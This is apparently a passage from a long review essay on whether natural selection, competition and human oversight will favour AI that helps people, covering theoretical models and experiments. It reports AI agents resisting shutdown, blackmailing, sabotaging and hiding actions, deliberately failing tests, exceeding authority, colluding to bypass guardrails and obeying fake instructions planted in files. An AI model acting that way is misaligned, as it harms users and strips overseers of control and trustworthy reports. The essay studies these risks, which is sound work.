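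Bardi expects AI systems to move mostly into orbit, where sunlight provides an uninterrupted 1,360 watts per square metre, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground. Systems in orbit would have to get rid of waste heat and withstand radiation, and they would still need minerals. Even in this hopeful scenario, people would have few minerals, less technology and a smaller population.

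The comparison with a treeline is weaker than it looks. Trees can't grow above the treeline, but solar panels still produce some power in cloudy places, as Bardi acknowledges. Even if an AI population spread into space, it would leave its land on Earth to people only if the land was no longer worth using or the AIs cared about them. Bardi doesn't expect people to move into space, so they could not escape the competition that way.

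Reducing the overlap helps humans, but growth in the AI's carrying capacity can cancel the benefit. With an AI carrying capacity of 250, lowering both competition coefficients from 0.5 to 0.2 would let humans survive at a population of about 52 instead of dying out. If the AI's effect on humans fell to 0.05, they would die out only if its carrying capacity reached 2,000. Smith's proposed laws limiting data centres' use of land and energy could keep the niches separate without changing the AI's goals, but only as long as people could enforce them.

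## Whether natural selection favours AI that helps humans

In 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day rule the world and treat people kindly. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, he argued that machines would look after people as people look after their horses and dogs, because machines would need people to fuel, repair and build them. This complete dependence would last only until machines could reproduce on their own, which he thought people were eager to bring about. He ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed.

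Butler's conjecture could fail even while machines depend on people completely. Machines as a group may need people, but a single machine gains nothing by being kind if people maintain the unkind ones just as well. Helping also uses time and energy, so machines that don't help could become more common. Whether AI will help people therefore depends partly on which systems people choose to copy, repair and pay for.

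### Competition between AI systems

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will probably make the most influential AI systems selfish. Selfish behaviour here means spreading a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends harm. A cuckoo is selfish in this sense when it lays its eggs in another bird's nest.

Natural selection needs three conditions, which Hendrycks takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. Web browsers meet these conditions without genes. Internet Explorer lost its users to faster and safer rivals, and Microsoft later built a browser on the same technology as Google's Chrome. AI systems also meet the conditions, since companies sell many different models, base new versions on old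 ones and imitate whatever succeeds.

Hendrycks expects selfish AI systems to spread because they have more options. Suppose some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught. If both groups of agents start out the same size and the looser rule lets the second grow by 2% a month relative to the first, it will be about twice as large after three years. But if the authorities then caught and shut down half of the second group, its advantage would disappear. The argument therefore depends on how often selfish systems are caught.

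Competition can also lead companies to give AIs more freedom. Checking an AI's work is expensive, so a company whose AI has gone months without a serious mistake may stop checking, and rivals may have to do the same to keep up. If AIs then start to design their successors, people will have less influence over how those successors behave. Hendrycks accepts that companies and countries could prevent this by coordinating, but it would take an unprecedented effort.

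### Domesticated and feral AI

Boudry and Friederich (2024) point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that dogs also meet Lewontin's three conditions, but many breeds are gentle and obedient. Breeders killed dogs that attacked people or kept them from reproducing. Unguided selection tends to produce selfish animals, but breeders can select for the traits they want. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI developers resemble breeders, because they decide which models to train, release and withdraw. GPT-5, for example, did not emerge from GPT-4 competing with other language models in the wild.

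Competition between companies doesn't necessarily change this. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demand it. In 1988, the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed the airline's poor security and contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI will be harder to regulate than aircraft because it has far more uses and its engineers understand it less well. Their comparison also works best when customers suffer the harm themselves. Passengers avoid an unsafe airline, but a company might keep an AI that made money by deceiving other people.

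Domesticated AI isn't always safe either. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could similarly select AI systems for their ability to kill.

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this test, an AI that copied itself without human supervision would become feral. Natural selection would also require the copies to vary. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) found that a language model can reproduce with variations that its descendants inherit, but a family of models stops evolving once its copies are perfect.

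Going feral depends mainly on independence, because a feral AI would have to keep itself running. Giving an AI more latitude could be a step towards that. A company that let an agent rent servers and start new copies of itself would have given the agent control over its own reproduction, even if the company could still take that control back.

Boudry and Friederich add that a highly intelligent AI might plan its own successors instead of leaving them to blind selection. This is a reason to doubt that natural selection would shape such an AI, but the AI might still not be friendly, because its plans might disregard people.

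In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. But they find the comparison with farm animals too reassuring. Farmers select cows for milk, which doesn't make the cows harder to control, while developers select AI for intelligence, which might. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that chess programs now play far better than any person and are no harder to control than before. This is weak evidence about general-purpose agents, because a chess program can only play chess.

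The two sides also disagree about models that anyone can download and modify. Müller and colleagues think that so many people copying and changing AI systems looks more like an ecosystem than a farm. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers with no central plan bred most crops and dogs. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues add that developers can judge a complex AI only by its visible behaviour, so their tests could miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Boudry accepts in *What Does AI Want?* that this carries some risk. Breeders did work this way for thousands of years, as he notes, but they were not breeding anything that could cause a catastrophe on its own.

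Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating AI. They also agree that feral AI would be hard to eliminate, because each attempt would spare the systems best at evading it, just as antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria. Boudry still expects a long contest between obedient and feral AIs, with the obedient ones hunting the feral ones, rather than a human defeat. Boudry also notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But parasites need their hosts, so the comparison is weak evidence about an AI that could survive without people.

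How close AI is to becoming feral is still disputed, and there is no agreed way to measure it. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't make much use of the distinction until someone turns it into measurable limits.

### Helping as insurance

Lo and Zhao turn Butler's conjecture into a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. Their model follows competing lineages, or families of AI systems that share a design and pass on their behaviour. Each lineage has many copies. In each generation (one cycle of training and deployment), a copy either helps people, for example by running a public health service, or uses all its resources to make more copies. Each lineage passes on a trait called its aligned share, which is the fraction of its copies that help people.

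Copies in the same AI lineage share weights, software and data centres, so one fault can stop them all. After such a failure, a copy survives only if someone restores it. Helping people slows a lineage's growth in normal times, but it protects the lineage after a failure if people prefer to restore copies that helped them. Lineages that help enough then leave more copies in the long run, even if the AI doesn't care about people or understand why they restore it.

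Suppose each generation has a 2% chance of a shared failure, or about one failure every 50 generations. Helping uses 10% of a copy's resources. People restore every copy that helped and no others, and the AI can't repair itself. The table shows five lineages that start at the same size and go through 49 normal generations, then one failure. Sizes are percentages of the size that a lineage with no helpful copies reaches just before the failure.

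| Aligned share | Size before the failure | Size after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 61% | 6.1% |
| 20% | 37% | 7.4% |
| 50% | 8.1% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The lineage that never helps grows fastest but then disappears. The lineage in which every copy helps loses nothing in the failure, but it grows so slowly that it ends up about one-thirteenth the size of the lineage with an aligned share of 20%. No other share does better than 20%, so lineages with that share eventually become the most common.

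### The formula for the aligned share

When restoration is the only thing people offer, Lo and Zhao find that natural selection favours this aligned share:

Aligned share = p ÷ c − (1 − p) × (1 − s) ÷ (2s − 1) − (1 − p) × (k ÷ h) ÷ (2s − 1)

Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each generation, and c is the fraction of a copy's resources that helping uses. People restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they choose. It must be above 0.5, because at 0.5 people choose at random and selection favours giving no help. k is how much the AI can repair by itself, and h is how much people can repair. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1.

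Lo and Zhao call the first term, p ÷ c, the hedge. It measures the value of helping as insurance, which is higher when failures are common or helping takes few resources. The next term, leakage, accounts for repairs that unhelpful copies get by mistake. The last term, substitution, accounts for self-repair, which makes human repair less valuable.

In the example, the hedge is 0.02 ÷ 0.10 = 0.2. There is no leakage because people choose perfectly, and no substitution because the AI can't repair itself, so the aligned share is 20%. If self-repair is a tenth as strong as human repair, substitution subtracts 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.098, and the share falls to about 10%. It reaches zero when self-repair is about a fifth as strong. Selection can therefore stop favouring AI that helps people long before the AI can manage without them.

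Mistakes by people have a similar effect, as the next table shows for the same chance of failure and the same cost of helping.

| How often people choose correctly | Aligned share with no self-repair | Aligned share if self-repair is a tenth of human repair |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |

Even if the AI depends on people for every repair, people must choose correctly about 86% of the time before selection favours any helping. Dependence therefore protects people only if they can tell which systems helped them and act on it, a condition missing from Butler's argument.

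People can also reward helpful systems in normal times, for example with more computing power. If people choose perfectly and the reward is worth 5% of a copy's normal output, the aligned share doubles to 40%. A reward of 10% makes up for all the output a copy loses by helping, and selection then favours lineages in which every copy helps. Rewards probably matter more than repairs today, because customers pay for useful AI every day, while failures that stop a whole family of systems are rare. But customers reward AI for helping them, and what helps them may not help everyone else.

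### Two routes to independence

An AI lineage could come to need human repair less by building its own backup systems. In the example, a copy that spends a tenth of its resources on helping people can count on them to restore it, so one copy's entire resources, spent this way, would secure ten restorations. If the same resources spent on backup systems secured eleven, lineages that built backups would outgrow those that helped people.

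The aligned share declines gradually as self-repair improves, provided self-repair takes no resources. If lineages have to spend resources on it, Lo and Zhao find that the share drops straight to zero once backups become the better use of those resources. Helpfulness would stay steady until then, even as the technology improved, so observers would get no warning. People could delay the drop by repairing more or by choosing more accurately which systems to repair.

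The AI population could also outgrow the human ability to repair it, even if its technology never improved. Suppose people can make only a fixed number of repairs after each failure, and self-repair starts a hundredth as strong as human repair. The aligned share is then 19%. If the number of copies grows tenfold, each can expect only a tenth as much human repair, so self-repair is now a tenth as strong as human repair, and the aligned share falls to 10%. When the population is a little over 20 times its original size, selection no longer favours any helping.

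Under this second route, AI systems permanently stop helping humans only if their population can keep growing without human repair. If it can't, failures keep shrinking the population, and helping may become worthwhile again. Some repairs also don't run out this way, because one software patch can fix every copy that needs it.

### Why people might stop checking

Finding out which systems have been helpful takes work, but everyone benefits when AI is more helpful. Each person therefore has a reason to leave the checking to others, which economists call free riding. In the example, if some people always chose correctly which copies to restore and everyone else chose at random, at least 71% of people would have to always choose correctly for the average accuracy to reach 86%.

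Lo and Zhao model how natural selection among people affects whether helpful AI survives. If careful and careless people benefit equally from helpful AI, the careless ones have more descendants because they avoid the effort of checking. Careful people eventually disappear, and so does helpful AI. If careful people keep enough of the benefit for themselves, carefulness can spread, but only if enough people are careful to begin with.

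This problem is unlikely to develop through genes or family habits, since AI could change completely within one human generation. Free riding could develop much faster between companies, if each relied on its rivals to pay for safety tests. But people often solve such problems by sharing the expense. For example, few diners inspect restaurant kitchens, because governments employ inspectors to do it. Lo and Zhao accept that institutions could change their result.

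People also need their own skills to check AI, and those skills may fade. Another model by Lo and Zhao treats human skills as insurance against AI failures. If staying independent of AI reduces people's growth by 30%, and AI fails badly in 10% of human generations, selection keeps people independent a third of the time, and less often if failures become rarer. More reliable AI therefore gives people less reason to keep their skills and AI lineages less reason to help people.

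The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg take a more hopeful view of growing dependence. They suggest that humans and AI could merge into a single evolutionary unit, with people providing energy and reproduction (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, 2025). Such a merger might be stable, but people would lose some of their autonomy, as cells did when they became parts of animals.

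### When some helping is too little

Natural selection can favour some help for humans, but not enough for them to survive. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful AI copies make the human population grow faster, and self-directed copies make it grow more slowly or shrink. Both effects strengthen as AI becomes more common relative to people. If these effects can grow without limit, and a self-directed copy does as much harm as a helpful copy does good, more than 50% of copies must be helpful for people to survive. A share of 20% would be enough only if each helpful copy did more than four times as much good as a self-directed one did harm. If the share is too low and the AI population can outgrow the human population without human help, the human population shrinks towards zero.

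Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of values, assuming that AI can't repair itself, and the aligned share exceeded what people needed in only 2.4% of them. If people also gave helpful copies a reward worth 20% of their normal output, this rose to 36.4%. With more favourable ranges for the chance of failure, what a copy loses by helping, human accuracy and the share that people need, it rose to 99.7% even without rewards. These figures suggest that helping is fragile when it depends on repairs alone, but they are not probabilities, because nobody has measured the quantities behind them.

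The human and AI populations can also reinforce each other's growth or decline. More people can do more repairs, so AI lineages benefit more from helping them, and more helpful AI lets the human population grow. If the human population declines, people can do fewer repairs, AI lineages benefit less from helping, and the human population declines further.

Lo and Zhao simulated this as a race. Humans needed an aligned share above 32%, which was possible only if they could repair nearly six times as much as the AI could repair by itself. They started below that level. The human population grew at first because there was little AI to harm it, but the AI population was growing too. Humans prevailed within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs, which had the same starting point but different random failures.

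Luck early in a run could decide the result. In one run, five failures in the first human generation held the AI population back, and people grew numerous enough to make helping them worthwhile. In another, there was only one failure in that time, and the AI population grew faster. The share of aligned AIs fell to zero, and people declined towards extinction.

But Lo and Zhao prove that an AI population can't drive humans to zero if it depends on people for every repair. As the human population falls, people make fewer repairs, so each failure destroys more of the AI population and reduces the harm it does. In one simulation, only 20% of AI copies helped people, fewer than people needed. The human population fell, the AI population collapsed, humans recovered, and then the AI population began to grow again. The competition equations gave a similar result when AI's carrying capacity depended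 on the number of people.

This protection is limited. The proof allows the human population to fall very low before it recovers, and a real population reduced to a few scattered groups might never recover. The proof also requires that the AI cannot repair itself at all, which is stricter than requiring that it need some human help.

### Penalties and what remains after them

People can influence how AI evolves more directly by penalising systems that don't help them, refusing to deploy or fund them. Lo and Zhao find that genuine helpfulness wins only if this penalty is neither too weak nor too strong. A weak penalty leaves self-directed systems with an advantage. A very strong one does so much damage to helpful systems mistaken for unhelpful ones that the most successful systems are those that only look helpful or that copy themselves where people can't stop them. If people misjudge systems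 too often, no level of penalty makes genuine helpfulness win.

Mohseni found that large enough sanctions can keep aligned variants in the majority, but larger sanctions can backfire if monitors punish the wrong systems and others can avoid detection. In that case, better evaluation would help more than harsher punishment.

The effects of control may also fade once it ends. Selection then moves the share of aligned AI systems towards the level that people's remaining repairs and rewards support, however high the share was before. Control could have a lasting effect if it removed every self-directed variety, because selection can't favour a variety that doesn't exist, but new self-directed varieties might appear later.

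The decline could be too slow to notice. In three sets of simulations, the share of aligned systems still averaged at least 87% during the first human generation after control ended. Its long-run level was between 20% and 48%, which it typically took 600 to 2,200 training cycles to approach. A population of AI systems could therefore behave well for decades after people gave up control and still behave badly later.

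### How realistic the assumptions are

Lo and Zhao describe their results as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts. They acknowledge that they specify how AI affects human growth instead of deriving it from an economic model, and often assume AI behaviour adjusts immediately. The AI systems they model also don't plan, whereas a more capable AI might anticipate how people will judge it or influence the institutions that judge it.

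In the model, every helpful copy has the same good effect and every self-directed copy has the same bad one, at any given level of AI influence. Real effects could vary enormously. A system that quietly copied itself onto unused computers might do people no harm, and people would then need no help from AI to survive. But one system that helped to create a pandemic could do more damage than a million helpful ones could repair. An average can't capture that risk, so a high share of aligned systems would not make people safe from it.

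The model's treatment of inheritance is also doubtful. A lineage's aligned share never changes, so the overall share shifts only because some lineages outgrow others. A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), considers two other ways for AI to evolve: later models can inherit what earlier ones learned, and AI agents can decide for themselves where to search for improvements. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues likewise expect AI to improve by design without waiting for random mutations.

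Deliberate design could make the outcome better or worse than the formula predicts. A developer who found that only 20% of a model's copies were helping could retrain the next version, and no company is likely to train its models the same way for 600 cycles. Boudry and Friederich point out that companies borrow one another's ideas, so behaviour can spread between lineages that would otherwise compete. These objections are strongest while people design AI. If AI systems took over the design, they could remove helpful behaviour as quickly as human developers could restore it.

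The insurance argument also assumes that copies of the same model act independently, so that some help while others don't. Lo and Zhao find that if all copies in a lineage act alike, selection favours either complete helpfulness or none. In the example with a 2% chance of failure, every copy would help if the AI had no self-repair, but helping would disappear once self-repair reached 0.6% of human repair, compared with about 20% when copies act independently. Copies of one model share the same weights and often behave similarly, so the real limit could be well below 20%.

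Finally, the model measures autonomy by how well AI recovers from a shared failure compared with how well people can restore it, which is only one part of independence. An AI with good backups in several data centres would count as highly autonomous, even though it would stop running if people stopped supplying electricity. If people could cut power only to unhelpful systems, they could still favour helpful ones in a way that the repair formula leaves out.

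The formula also doesn't include latitude or horizon. Two lineages with the same backups would have the same aligned share, even if one needed approval for every action and the other could spend money and start new copies freely. More latitude could still matter indirectly, by letting an AI buy its own backups or by making its behaviour harder for people to check. Nobody knows how people would choose which systems to restore after a real failure. If data centres restarted every system whose owner had paid the bill, regardless of how it had behaved, the accuracy in the formula would be 0.5, and repairs would give AI no reason to help.

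## What experiments on AI models show

The theories described so far make assumptions about what an AI wants. Experiments can show what existing models do when following instructions would shut them down, restrict them or stop them finishing a task. But few experiments change an agent's autonomy while keeping the model and the task the same, and none of those described here changes it at all. Most change the threat the agent faces or the wording of its instructions.

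### Giving an agent more or less freedom

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test. It put 15 models through 142 scenarios in which a simulated person hands an agent a decision about the agent itself. In one, a hospital pharmacy agent finds faults in its own dose checks and has to file a safety report that will lead to its removal. Zhang and colleagues looked for self-preservation, meaning any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse the agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. They also checked the agent's action log to see whether the person got the outcome they needed.

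In the standard version of 12 scenarios, the agent receives only a goal. The person describes the problem, leaves the decision to the agent and then stays silent. The agent's self-preservation blocked the needed outcome in 24% of these episodes. In a version with less autonomy, the agent's instructions name the first tools to use, and the person asks for each of those steps in turn. The rate fell to about 17%.

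In the version of the test that gave agents less autonomy, cases of self-preservation in which they gave the task as their reason fell from 12% of episodes to about 6%. Cases in which they cited their own fate did not change. This suggests that an agent left to decide alone is more likely to put its task ahead of what the person needs, but no more likely to protect itself for its own sake. However, the version with less autonomy also gives clearer directions, which could explain some of the difference. The agent has the same tools in both versions, so the test doesn't show what wider permissions would do.

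*Instrumental Choices* (2026) comes closer to testing permissions. It gave agents realistic tasks with a shortcut that broke a rule. Agents rarely took the shortcut, but they did so more often when it was more useful or was the only way to succeed. These conditions had more effect than raising the stakes or mentioning the agent's survival. Giving agents more latitude could likewise increase the risk, because they would have more shortcuts to choose from. The study found no direct evidence that agents were planning coherently against their users.

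In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents that asked the user before completing a task exceeded their authority less often than those that didn't ask. This is only a correlation, and models that ask may be more careful in general. Agents exceeded their authority in 17.9% of cases when doing so would directly harm someone's safety or privacy and in 20.8% when it would not, but this difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

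An agent can have more freedom in practice than its controls are meant to allow, because requiring approval helps only if people refuse the right requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) randomly assigned people to different ways of controlling an agent. Those who reviewed actions as the agent worked still allowed 40% of the ones that went too far. In an early sample of 94 people, those who wrote their own permission rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed actions.

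### Threatening an agent's access or survival

In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, the severity of the threat affected agents' resistance more than their autonomy did. Agents blocked the needed outcome in 24% of episodes when threatened with permanent deletion, and in 12% when threatened with losing autonomy through a restricted or supervised mode.

Requests to give up access or computing power led to self-preservation in 69% of episodes, a higher rate than for any other kind of decision. All 15 models resisted at least sometimes. This resembles Omohundro's prediction that AI systems will try to acquire and keep resources, but the agents may also have resisted because they couldn't finish their work without access. The scenarios combined the loss of access with other pressures, such as severe consequences and no outside review, so the figure doesn't show that agents resist losing access more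 than they resist deletion alone.

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these motives with pairs of similar scenarios. Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no consequences, which looks like self-protection. But when a coding agent had to uninstall itself and delete its memory, the rate of self-preservation rose from 10% to 54% if the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, even though the agent could have told the person about them. Agents also protected an ordinary software tool from a cost cut at least as often as they protected themselves.

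Across all scenarios, self-preservation occurred in 26.4% of episodes, but the rate ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for its older Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 61%, while the more capable Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates, so more capable models don't always show more self-preservation. These rates also combine very different behaviours. In 43% of its self-preservation cases, Haiku handed the decision back to the person, which counted as delay because the person had delegated it, though some users would prefer an agent that did this. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted covertly in 55% of its cases, for example by claiming to have done something it had not.

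Changing who has to act can reduce the harm even if the agent still resists. Agents blocked the outcome in 82% of self-preservation cases when they had to carry out the unwelcome step themselves, but in fewer than half when the step would happen automatically unless they interfered. They objected more often in the automatic version but usually let the step go ahead.

### Whether agents stop when told to

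Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

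Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When Palisade told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when Palisade added that the models should comply even if this interrupted their task, and to 2% when it said that the instruction to comply took priority over all others.

Researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply with the shutdown, which was to keep asking for problems until it happened. The models stopped resisting, even when told that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A model trying to survive should have resisted more after hearing this, so the earlier resistance probably came from confusion about which instruction mattered most.

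Thorstad adds that shutdown resistance in a single maths task, where nothing serious was at stake, is weak evidence that AI would resist shutdown during a catastrophe. This criticism is fair, but the results still matter for everyday oversight, because people in a hurry may not explain that stopping takes priority over everything else.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested more ordinary conditions in *ShutdownMod*. They took records of agents doing programming work, inserted a request to stop at different points, and let a model respond. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request was genuine. In 63,000 tests, the seven models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% on tasks based on real developers' conversations.

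The highest non-compliance rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one of the benchmarks, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at or below 0.3% on all of them. Some agents confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on anyway, often saying that they wanted to finish the task. In all three sets, agents complied most often when told that their task had been cancelled. This is consistent with the idea that they were mainly trying to finish their work, since a cancelled task no longer needs finishing.

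Without the signature check, some models became much less likely to stop. Fable 5's non-compliance rate rose from 0% to 23% on one benchmark, and Qwen's rose to 47.5%. But ignoring an unverified message can be sensible, because an attacker could use a fake shutdown request to disrupt someone's work. A model that complies in a shutdown test may do so because it is easy to fool. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake requests in the files that agents were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none.

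These tests also offer a little evidence about longer tasks. On one benchmark, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the work to 1.2% near the end, partly because agents said they had nearly finished. On the other benchmark, it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and then fell to 1.9%. In the developers' conversations, it barely changed. The tests also measured how much work an agent had already done rather than how far ahead it planned, so the effect of a longer horizon remains uncertain.

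### Blackmail, sabotage and biased judgements

In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, a model with access to a fictional company's emails could learn that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. Anthropic tested 16 models, and according to the programmer Simon Willison, models from every developer did something harmful in at least some cases when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Some leaked confidential information to competitors.

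The study also tested the two motives separately. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, a threat of replacement was enough to produce harmful acts without any conflict over goals, and a conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction was enough to make models leak documents without any threat. No model resorted to blackmail when both motives were absent. Rules against such behaviour reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it. Because the models had similar access to the company's systems throughout, the study shows how a threat or a goal conflict can affect an agent that has freedom to act, but not how much that freedom itself adds to the risk.

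Later Claude models did much better on this test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that the problem was first found in the Claude 4 family, the first that Anthropic checked for misalignment during training. According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score. Anthropic blamed the original behaviour on internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on surviving.

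A perfect score on one test doesn't rule out similar behaviour elsewhere. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in more recent models. In one scenario, an AI company's research agent had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, but its human colleagues had decided to go ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in a combined 200 runs, but they often blocked or changed the experiment and told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of 20 runs.

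Open interference is easier to correct than secret sabotage, but both override a human decision. The agents could have refused to help instead, which would have been better.

In another experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether an AI had followed its operator's instructions. The AI had refused on ethical grounds, for instance because the operator wanted help with mass surveillance, so the correct answer was always no. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 86% of the time when it learned that a truthful answer would help train future models not to refuse. The model was wrong 17% of the time when a truthful answer would instead encourage refusals. The transcripts were the same, so the expected effect on future AI systems changed the model's judgement.

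This kind of conflict is hard for people to notice, because the model appears to be doing its job. A stricter definition of following instructions reduced Mythos Preview's errors from 86% to 7%, and the model often declined to answer instead. Models from other companies made far fewer errors. However, Lynch and colleagues had chosen transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, and other issues might affect other models.

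Some tests have found little or no sabotage. Google reported in October 2026 that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. Zhang and colleagues' independent finding that the same model had the lowest rate of the 15 is consistent with Google's report. Together with Claude's improvement on the blackmail test, these results suggest that developers can reduce such behaviour without making their models less capable. But even a 4% rate in difficult scenarios could mean many failures if millions of people used the model.

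### When agents compete with each other

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which three agents, all copies of the same model, shared a computer. Each had four hours to convert a program into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately getting in their way. They sabotaged one another's work, shut down one another's programs and sometimes locked the others out.

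Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. But the Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace, so greater capability didn't simply make agents more peaceful. In many runs that ended in a truce, agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene.

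The agents in this experiment could come into conflict without valuing power or survival, because each had an ordinary task that it could not complete while the others completed theirs, and enough access to stop them. But Anthropic did not compare agents with more and less access, so the experiment can't show how much access contributed. The incompatible tasks also guaranteed a conflict. Anthropic says that behaviour in real use inspired the design, but the results don't show how often such conflicts happen outside the experiment.

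The experiment pitted AIs against each other, and people could have settled the dispute by changing the instructions. An agent might also treat a person differently from a rival program. Still, an agent that sabotages whatever blocks its task could also sabotage a person's work if it got in the way. Each agent was already working against someone else's instructions when it attacked the others.

Cooperation between AI systems can also be bad for people. In some runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to decide which language the program should use, and the losers abandoned the tasks their users had given them. In a separate pricing game, agents that were supposed to compete for customers cooperated at the customers' expense. When they could talk privately, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and they matched prices even without direct communication.

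Agents can also obstruct one another without being hostile. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no way to coordinate. The agents flooded the system with requests, and in one run it accepted only 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) simulated agents that moved around a grid looking for energy. They could reproduce if they had enough and died if they ran out. Nobody told them to survive. They often shared energy when it was plentiful, but several models killed other agents when it was scarce, with attack rates above 80% in the most extreme conditions. When the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a deadly area, the share that obeyed fell from 100% to 33%.

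This experiment comes closest to testing independence, because the agents had to find their own energy. The treasure result is more relevant to conflict with people than the killings are, because an agent had to choose between surviving and following an instruction. But the simulation looks like a survival game, and models have learned from a lot of text about such games, so an agent may have attacked others because that is how players usually win.

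Longer simulations have produced more dramatic stories but weaker comparisons. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) at Emergence AI built a continuously running virtual world because they thought short tests would miss changes that take weeks to appear. Its ten agents could hold meetings, use money and form governments. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the company ran five versions in May 2026, each with a different model in charge. Claude's world was the safest, while Grok's agents committed 180 crimes and died out within four days. The science magazine Shaastra reported that society broke down in every world but one.

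Each model was tested in only one world, so chance could explain much of the difference. A single early crime might have set off many others. The crimes were also between AI agents in a virtual town, so they are weak evidence about how the same models would treat people.

Emergence AI's later work is more relevant to human control. In September 2026, it ran eight simulations of how leading models handle cybersecurity threats. Angelo (2026) reported in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* that agents could easily work together to get around safety restrictions. This makes it riskier to use AIs to monitor one another. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) describes a study in which models disobeyed instructions to protect other models, although critics thought the test design, or the models recognising that they were being tested,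 might explain the results.

### Whether failures on longer tasks are deliberate

An agent that works for longer might pursue a harmful goal more effectively, or it might just make more mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' errors are. An error is systematic if a model gives the same wrong answer to a question ten times, and mostly random if the wrong answer is different each time. Their measure, incoherence, is the share of total error that is random, from 0 to 1.

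Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. This wasn't only because harder tasks take longer. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were much more incoherent, even though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

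Hägele and colleagues found that larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors were at least as random as those of smaller models. They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. In that case, giving AI systems longer tasks would increase the risk of accidents more than the risk of conflict.

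But systematic errors can grow even when random errors make up a larger share of the total. Suppose a model's total error doubles from 10 to 20 on a longer task, while the random share rises from 50% to 70%. The systematic part still grows from 5 to 6. Developers can also reduce random errors by combining several attempts, but this doesn't remove systematic ones.

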